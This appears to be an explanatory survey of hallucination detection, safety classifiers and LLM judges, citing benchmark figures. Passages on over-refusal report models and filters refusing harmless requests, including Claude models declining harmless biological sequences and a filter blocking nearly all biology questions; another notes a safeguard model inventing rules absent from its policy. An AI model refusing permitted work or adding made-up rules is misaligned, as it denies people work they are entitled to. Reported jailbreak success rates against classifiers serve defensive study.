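"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. The models had to answer from memory because they made too few mistakes to study when given the source passages. For each question, one answer was generated at low temperature and graded as right or wrong. Ten more were generated at a higher temperature, and GPT-3.5 judged which of them meant the same so that semantic entropy could be computed. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations.

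These results show that many errors of the 2023 models were arbitrary. But grouping answers by meaning caused some false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, and the software counted these as different meanings. A question can also have several good answers. A criminal trial may have 6 or 12 jurors, depending on the jurisdiction, so a model that gives both numbers across its samples has not necessarily made a mistake.

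The method needs more steps for long answers. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim could answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but each additional claim requires more model calls.

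### When the model repeats its mistake

Identical wrong answers, like the ten in the example, are common. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. The wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average, but the AUROC was only 0.58.

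The problem does not seem to be smaller in newer models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, tested 13 methods on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, all ten answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong. On answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, plain semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, and it was no better than guessing on four of the seven datasets.

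Some of this unanimity may come from the grouping. The BNY team grouped answers by how close they were on a numerical map of meanings, which can miss a changed name or figure, such as "Sydney" for "Canberra". The 99% comes from a dataset of financial summaries with deliberately confusable names and numbers. A variant that uses the degree of similarity between answers instead of grouping them raised the AUROC on this dataset from 0.49 to 0.75 for GPT-5.4. But the AUROC stayed at 0.47 for the older GPT-4.1-mini, so finer measurement does not always help.

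Sampling temperature also affects detection. *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations with low semantic entropy when answers were sampled from Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. This is expected, because a lower temperature makes the most likely answer come up more often. But a higher temperature does not always improve detection. In the BNY study, a detector that combined several signals did best at 1.2 on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, but at 0.5 on ambiguous questions.

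In long texts, an unsupported claim can look more certain when it follows another one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined unsupported claims in text by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that came directly after another unsupported claim than for the first claim in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as first claims. Once a model has invented a university for someone, the text that follows presumably stays consistent with it, so repeated samples agree.

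Still, models give many wrong answers despite assigning some probability to the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that, in nine Qwen and Llama models, 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs came after the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2. At that probability, ten samples will probably include the correct answer at least once, and comparing them will reveal the disagreement.

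### Stated and computed confidence

Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two common versions. In one, the model rates its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100, which takes one extra call and needs only the model's text output. In the other, P(True), the model judges whether its answer is correct, and the detector reads the probability of the word "True". Farquhar and colleagues gave P(True) other sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples, and it reached an AUROC of 0.698. It did better with larger models, so it may have become more competitive since.

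The confidence that models state in their answers tends to be too high. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a study in which stated confidence exceeded accuracy for every model tested. The paper partly attributes this to tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, because guessing can then earn a point while admitting uncertainty can't. Confidence ratings can still help rank answers if the model gives lower numbers to its worse ones, but a rating of "90" can't be taken as a 90% chance of being right.

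Token probabilities require no extra call if the provider returns them, and they are good at exposing a doubtful detail in an otherwise fluent answer. In one of the BNY team's examples, the model wrote 2021 when the correct date was 15 December 2022. Most measures would rate the two answers as almost identical in meaning, but the token probabilities may show the model's uncertainty at the final digit. On the same dataset of finance and law questions, using the three most likely tokens at each position instead of one raised the AUROC of a token-based score from 0.62 to 0.72, but GPT-5.4's interface returned only one.

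This method also misses confident errors. When all samples agreed on a wrong answer, so that semantic entropy missed it, token uncertainty was lower than for a typical correct answer in 21% to 56% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline questions it can't answer writes "I don't know" with high probability, so token uncertainty can't distinguish its refusals from confident correct answers. On questions about citations, wrong answers tended to have lower uncertainty than correct ones, which is another reason to check citations by looking them up.

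Because the signals fail on partly different answers, several detectors combine them. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, describe one called BSDetector. It samples several answers and computes a consistency score *O*, which is high when they agree with the original answer. It also asks the model follow-up questions about whether the answer is correct, and turns "Correct", "Not sure" and "Incorrect" into 1, 0.5 and 0 to get a score *S*. The overall confidence is

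C = β*O* + (1 − β)*S*,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of consistency. Take the ten answers of "Sydney" again, with *O* = 1 and an invented β of 0.7. If the model replies "Incorrect" when asked, C falls to 0.7. If it replies "Correct", C is 1, and the error passes with full marks.

Mueller's company, Cleanlab, used the same combination in its Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) and added a third signal based on probabilities. TLM is a layer of software around an existing language model, so it needs no special training, and customers can switch to a newer model. It takes the prompt and the response and returns a score between 0 and 1. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* placed TLM, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, among the two best detectors on each of six RAG datasets, though none of the detectors did very well on a dataset of simplified explanations. Cleanlab published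 the comparison, so it is independent of the makers of Lynx and HHEM but not of TLM's.

Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both token probabilities and semantic entropy. It had or tied for the highest AUROC in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. The classifier needs labelled answers from the task at hand for training, whereas the simpler scores need some labelled data only to set a threshold.

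### Probes

A model's activations may contain information that its words don't show. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give one reason why a model might write a false statement even when its activations mark it as false. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", it must continue the sentence, and few true endings remain. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong.

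The SAPLMA probe was trained and tested on 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34. The software records the 4,096 activations of one layer of a language model as the model processes each statement. A small neural network then learns to predict from these numbers whether the statement is true. To make sure it did not just memorise facts about a topic, the researchers trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With half the statements true, average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT model and 83% for LLaMA 2. OPT itself did little better than chance when given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true.

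For OPT, the probe was most accurate at the 20th of 32 layers and more than six percentage points less accurate at the last, perhaps because the last layer mostly serves to predict the next token. Accuracy varied more by topic. At the 20th layer, it was 81% for cities but only about 61% for animals. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later tested SAPLMA and other probes on altered versions of true and false statements, and concluded that the probes rely on superficial resemblance to text from the model's training. A probe that does well on neat encyclopedic sentences may therefore do badly on the same facts in an unfamiliar form.

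*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) trained a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of truth. For each training question, the researchers sampled ten answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from the model's activations during a single answer, so only training requires repeated sampling. The label comes from disagreement among the model's own answers, so no one has to supply correct ones. The probe also works on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so a product could use it to decline a question or send it to a search engine.

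On question sets not seen in training, these probes beat probes trained on correctness by 2 to 11 AUROC points out of 100, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On familiar question sets, they performed about equally well. Full semantic entropy remained more accurate than either but took about ten times as much computation. A probe of this kind presumably also misses the errors that semantic entropy misses, because a question that always gets the same wrong answer counts as low entropy in training. Probes trained on truth are designed to avoid this limitation. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, *The Confidence Manifold* reports 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

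### Flagging invented names during generation

Most of these experiments used answers of a sentence or less. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that score every token of a long answer as the model writes it. The probes target invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end, while a claim is often complete only at the end of a sentence.

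The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each entity in thousands of long answers. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the team planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labeling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The simplest probe multiplies each activation in one late layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

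For long answers by Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, this simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A stronger version, which also trains small additions to the model, reached 0.90. These additions can slightly change what the model writes, so the training includes a penalty that keeps the outputs close to the original. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than those trained on long text, so results from short questions may not hold for longer answers.

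At a false positive rate of 10%, the stronger probe caught 72% of invented entities. If one entity in ten were invented, about 44% of those it flagged would be invented. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for real products. They also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The probes are not designed to detect false relations between real things, such as a real scientist credited with another's discovery. However, they did well on mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 for the same Llama model, so they seem to detect something broader than invented names.

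### Reading a closed model's text with an open one

A company that uses a closed model can't attach a probe to it, but it can pass the text through an open model and examine that model instead. The earliest attempts failed. When Manakul and colleagues used the token probabilities of an open LLaMA model to judge GPT-3's sentences, the average probability scored 75%, barely above guessing. They suspected that models differ in style, so one model can assign low probabilities to ordinary words in another's text.

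Probes that read a model's activations transfer better between models. Obeso and colleagues found that when a probe on one model assessed text from another, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the first model. The probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some true statements.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) describes a detector that uses a small open model to check a closed model's answers. The small model reads a source document, a question and an answer, and a classifier trained on about 72,000 examples uses 18 kinds of measurement from that reading. The most useful measurements concern the small model's attention, the mechanism that links words across a text. They capture how strongly attention connects the answer to the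 source and how widely it spreads. One of the 18 is the score from Vectara's HHEM. The detector never calls the closed model, so the same installation can check answers from several providers.

On RAGTruth, seven open models, each at its best setting, had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84. Size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.5 billion parameters came within about 0.01 of one with 9 billion. On a benchmark held out of training, balanced accuracy was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck. Singh and colleagues blame document length, because they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters and those in the benchmark averaged around 3,000. The method needs a source document, so it measures faithfulness to that document more than the model's uncertainty.

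Marín proposes a check that needs no document, only a small model that places texts on a map of meanings. The check compares the direction from a question to its answer on this map with the average direction in a set of verified question-answer pairs. To collect realistic mistakes, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory. One answer described the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 as a way to correct protein folding, and the vocabulary it borrowed from that topic moves it away from a correct answer on the map. Another misdescribed GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows, but used ordinary database language, and an error of that kind barely changes an answer's position.

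## Detecting harmful content in prompts and answers

Whether a text is harmful depends on a policy, so developers of a safety classifier start by writing that policy. It lists categories of harm and describes what is allowed and forbidden in each. People or other models then label thousands of example texts according to the policy. The developers fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on the labeled texts until it can score new texts for each category.

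### From comment filters to Llama Guard

Perspective API returns six scores, for toxicity in general and for narrower attributes such as threats, insults and profanity. It scores each text without the conversation around it. Hartmann and colleagues compiled problems with the service. In early tests by Jigsaw, its developer, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it also marked replies arguing against hate as hateful. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, and Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed.

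OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an online service that scores text sent by developers, covered eleven categories, including self-harm, which Perspective lacks. OpenAI also published 1,680 labelled prompts in 2022, and developers still test new classifiers on them. Neither service suited chatbots very well. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that the moderation tools of the time did not distinguish a user's words from an AI system's, although users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly provide it. Each tool also enforced one fixed policy, and developers could not retrain it for their own product.

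Meta built Llama Guard to classify both prompts and answers, and its paper describes the process in unusual detail. The team wrote a policy with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. It took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and had a Llama model write answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which tests its systems by attacking them, then labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and gave it a category. Meta used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs to fine-tune the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and the rest for testing. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm.

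Llama Guard receives the list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the AI system. It replies "safe" or "unsafe", and if unsafe it adds the categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the system suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe, under criminal planning. The score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word. To get a score for a single category, a developer lists only that category in the instructions. Services that return a score for every category need the reverse operation, and Inan and colleagues took the highest:

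overall score = max(score₁, score₂, …, scoreₙ).

Scores of 0.02 for hate, 0.10 for self-harm and 0.71 for criminal planning would therefore give 0.71.

The team also trained the model to judge content by the list of categories it received rather than by a general notion of harm. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe".

### Refusals, more languages and unfinished answers

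Several organisations have since released similar classifiers. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, judges whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026). Developers can use the third judgement to count how often a chatbot refuses requests. Google's ShieldGemma is built on its Gemma models. IBM's Granite Guardian also checks whether an answer agrees with retrieved documents, so one model can check for both harm and hallucination. Meta has continued its own series up to Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters.

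Qwen3Guard, a classifier that Alibaba's Qwen Team released in 2025, supports 119 languages and dialects. The team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, about 85 times the size of Llama Guard's. Human labelling on that scale would have been expensive, so several Qwen models voted on most of the labels. To stop the classifier from treating certain phrasings as dangerous in themselves, the team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Chatbots trained to be safe rarely write harmful answers, so the team got those from models without safety training.

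Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. To find such texts, the team trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the label wherever the two classifiers disagreed. An operator can run the model in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe.

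Earlier open classifiers assessed an answer only once it was complete, when a user watching it appear would already have read it. Repeating the check every 32 tokens is wasteful because the classifier has to reread everything from the start each time. Stream, a version of Qwen3Guard, reads each token once and labels it immediately. Its training data had to mark where each harmful answer first became harmful. To find that point, its developers cut the answers off at successive tokens, had several models write continuations, and looked for the first token after which at least 85% of continuations were unsafe or controversial. A large model then had to confirm that the text up to that token was already unsafe, because some models continue even an innocent opening in a harmful way.

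Stream flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which prevents isolated false alarms. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first flagged token was in the sentence where human labellers had marked the start of the harm. Stream typically scored about two points lower than the version given the entire answer. Detection was slower when the text began with a model's reasoning, which tends to be long and disorganised. Stream found the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these cases.

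### Classifiers that read the policy

When a company changes its rules, it has to relabel examples and retrain an ordinary classifier. Llama Guard had already partly avoided this by letting developers give it a new list of categories, with a few examples of each if necessary. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, trained specifically to read a written policy, reason about a text under it and give a verdict. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows a simple set-up in which the policy serves as the model's standing instructions and the reply has to end in VIOLATION or SAFE.

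Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen with paracetamol, and it replies that most adults can take both at the usual doses. Here are two invented policies and the verdict each should produce.

| Policy | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A health information service: "General information that agrees with official guidance is allowed. Encouraging self-harm or telling people to ignore their doctor is a violation." | SAFE |
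| An online shop's customer service: "Telling customers whether a medicine is suitable for them is a violation. Refer them to a pharmacist." | VIOLATION |

A classifier trained on Llama Guard's six categories would presumably allow the exchange in both products, because nothing in it concerns violence, sex, weapons, drugs, self-harm or crime. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the shop only has to write the second policy.

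OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model judged each text under several policies at once and got credit for a text only if every verdict was right.

| Model | All verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
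| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |

The models are more accurate on individual policies than these figures suggest. If mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training clearly helped, but GPT-5 did slightly better than both open models on ToxicChat, a public set of user requests to a chatbot.

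OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every text takes a lot of time and computation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for harms with too few labelled examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. However, the explanations need some caution because, according to the evaluation report, the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy it received.

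### Which labels a classifier agrees with

Qwen Team compared its classifier, Qwen3Guard, in strict mode with several others. The scores below are F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) multiplied by 100. The first two columns each average seven datasets, and the last two come from RTP-LX, a set of prompts in many languages.

| Classifier | English prompts | English answers | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, Arabic |
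|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 79.4 | 70.7 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 75.9 | 67.5 | 37.6 | 44.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 70.0 | 65.9 | 76.1 | 59.8 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 85.8 | 79.9 | 93.9 | 17.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7 billion | 87.0 | 74.0 | 91.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.4 |

Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for English prompts by using whichever mode did better on each dataset. An operator could make that choice only after labelling some data. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen's, though Qwen3Guard still leads on answers. Newer versions are not always better, since Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 in every column. The largest difference is between languages. WildGuard had the best score of these six on the English RTP-LX prompts and by far the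 worst on the Arabic ones, so English results can't be used to choose a filter for other languages.

Differences in policy matter as much. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, which differ only in how they treat controversial texts. On the Aegis dataset, which has strict labels, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's 2022 prompts, whose labels are more permissive, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A low score can therefore mean that a classifier competently follows a different policy. On Qwen Team's own set of Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, WildGuard scored 17.8 and Qwen3Guard 88.6. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for false information about government actions, historical events and public figures, which a customer elsewhere might not want to enforce.

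Labels also depend on who assigns them, even when the only question is whether a response is a refusal. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models and agreed on 90.5% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. GPT-4o matched the final human labels 94% of the time. Judging harm is harder than recognising a refusal, so people would probably agree less often about it. A classifier that scores in the high nineties may partly have learned the habits of a particular group of labellers.

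### Harmless requests that trigger the filter

Over-refusal happens when a filter or the chatbot itself rejects harmless requests. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The over-refusal rate is the share of the safe prompts that a system refuses.

Classifiers differ in whether they more often flag safe text or miss unsafe text. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of them on prompts, models' reasoning and final answers. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 consistently flagged a much larger share of safe texts than they missed of unsafe ones. Only a few of the 18 balanced the two errors reasonably well.

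Benchmarks can hide this problem because most contain a far larger share of harmful texts than real traffic does. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduced a classifier called LR-GUARD and tested it on WildJailbreak. LR-GUARD missed 3.3% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.05% of harmless ones, yet its precision was 99% because the evaluation set has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. If 1% of prompts were harmful, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 10%. Precision should be higher in real traffic, since the harmless prompts in this test were written to resemble harmful ones and most people's requests don't.

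Chatbots that refuse on their own show a similar trade-off. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones near the boundary, with a rank correlation of 0.84. On average, the models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Questions about prejudice often have to mention it, which may explain the gap.

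Over-refusal can obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well three Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 83% of the toxins but also 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, declining 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none, but it allowed every sequence except one, which was harmless. A refusal from Sonnet 5 is therefore some evidence of a hazard, but a laboratory can't tell from it what is wrong with the sequence.

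### Personal data and copied text

Some classifiers also look for leaks of personal data. Software can find email addresses and card numbers by their format, but detecting names and medical details requires a model that uses context. Qwen3Guard's policy forbids unauthorised disclosure, but a phone number alone doesn't show whether its owner agreed to publication, because a company's public support line can look the same as a private individual's number.

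Copied text is harder for an ordinary classifier to detect than other harmful content. Qwen Team found that its model categorised harmful texts well except for copyright violations, and it attributes this weakness to the rarity of such examples. A more basic problem is that nothing in a paragraph from a novel marks it as copied, so the detector needs either the original for comparison or a model that has memorised it. Patronus AI, the company behind the hallucination detector Lynx, released CopyrightCatcher in 2024 to find passages from copyrighted books in models' answers. Even an exact match doesn't prove infringement, because the passage may be a short, lawful quotation or the user may have the right to reproduce it.

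### What the laboratories report about their own filters

Safety classifiers catch less harmful content when people deliberately try to evade them, so AI laboratories have built stronger ones for the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" that sets out what they should allow and block. A model generates training examples from this document, and the classifiers screen both what users send to Claude and what Claude writes.

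The first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that collects such figures. It also raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic estimated the computing cost for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) by sampling 1,000 real exchanges and counting the tokens that the classifiers would have to read and write for each.

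The filters have since come to need much less computation. Anthropic later reported an overhead of about 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also reported that the filters refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more efficient design, in which a probe reads Claude's activations as it answers and a small separate classifier checks the exchanges that look suspicious. When each was set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations, this combination used about a hundredth of the computation that the small classifier used alone.

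OpenAI also runs small, fast classifiers first to select what its Safety Reasoner will examine. In some cases the Safety Reasoner works while the user is already reading the answer, and OpenAI intervenes if it finds something unsafe. Safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

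A low average refusal rate can hide much higher rates in particular fields. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed flagged requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Early company data, reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the filter blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was intentional. Some research on treatments looks much like research on weapons. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic judged that a broad filter was better than delaying the model's release by weeks or months.

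The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions that Fable 5 handed to another model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results and symptoms, which the first policy had often blocked. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the filter.

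Wrongly blocked requests can also cost users money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* states that customers pay for requests that the biology filter blocks before Claude has written anything, but not for those that the cybersecurity filter blocks at that stage. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, and because false positives were rarest in the charged categories as of September 2026. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can cause a block.

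Filters can also miss harmful content because they are switched off. In August 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In June, when a filter was imprecise, Anthropic had still released Fable 5 but blocked nearly all of biology.

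## Using a language model as the judge, for answers and for agents

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks a text against a written policy. An LLM judge extends this to any quality that someone can describe, such as whether a customer-service reply answers the question. The judge is usually a general-purpose model with a prompt, so a team can build one in an afternoon without training data, but checking whether its verdicts are accurate takes longer.

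### Building a judge

A judging prompt supplies the answer, any evidence, a criterion and the form of the verdict. Here is an invented one for an online shop:

> Check a reply from our customer-service assistant against the criterion below.
>
> Returns policy: Customers can return unopened items within 30 days for a refund. We exchange opened items but do not refund them.
>
> Customer's question: (question goes here)
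>
> Reply: (reply goes here)
>
> Criterion: (criterion goes here)
>
> Judge only this criterion and give no credit for length. First quote the words that decide the matter and explain your reasoning in a sentence or two. Then write PASS, FAIL or UNSURE.

Suppose a customer opened a pair of headphones two weeks ago and now wants a refund. The table shows the expected verdicts on two possible replies.

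| Reply | Vague criterion: "The reply is helpful." | Precise criterion: "Everything the reply says about refunds agrees with the returns policy." |
|---|---|---|
| "Of course! You have 30 days to return them for a full refund. Just bring your receipt." | PASS | FAIL |
| "We can't refund opened headphones, but we can exchange them." | Could go either way | PASS |

The first reply is wrong, but it is friendly and direct, so a judge scoring helpfulness might pass it. The same judge might fail the second reply because it disappoints the customer. The precise criterion makes these errors less likely, but it covers only refunds, so the shop would need other criteria for tone and for whether the reply answers the question.

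The prompt requires reasons before the verdict because a model writes its output in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't affect it. The reasons also help staff see where a judge has misread the policy.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three kinds of verdict. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, a direct judge scores one answer, and a rubric-based judge says yes or no to each criterion on a list. Pairwise judging suits a choice between two versions of a product, but the better answer may still be unacceptable, and the method doesn't suit a guardrail, which has only one answer to check. Scores need a description of each level to make clear what separates a 3 from a 4.

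Rubrics are easier to interpret, but the share of criteria met can be misleading. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's work. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

### Calibrating on human labels

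To calibrate a judge, staff label a sample of answers, compare their labels with the judge's, and rewrite the criterion where the labels differ. They then need fresh answers for the final test, because they have fitted the criterion to the first sample. Some judges also have human-labelled examples in their prompts, including FaithJudge, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate.

Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose staff and the judge each fail 10 of 100 replies but agree on only 5 of those failures. They agree on 90 replies in all, although the judge has missed half the bad ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

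κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared in pairs, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels (first, second and tie) would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap may come from ties, since the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called ties and kappa presumably includes them.

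A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where the labels record whether answers are objectively correct. A public ranking of judges is therefore a poor substitute for labels from the product.

### Longer answers and favoured positions

Many judges favour longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. The team then held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, using a program that counted the words and sent back any summary that missed the target. The longer summary still won 57%, although the average difference in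 length fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can hold more information.

Norman and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on the verdict. The correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the first set of Guardian summaries. They used a single prompt and warn against assuming the problem is solved. Length seems to matter only for some tasks, and a team can check its own judge by counting how often it picks the longer answer.

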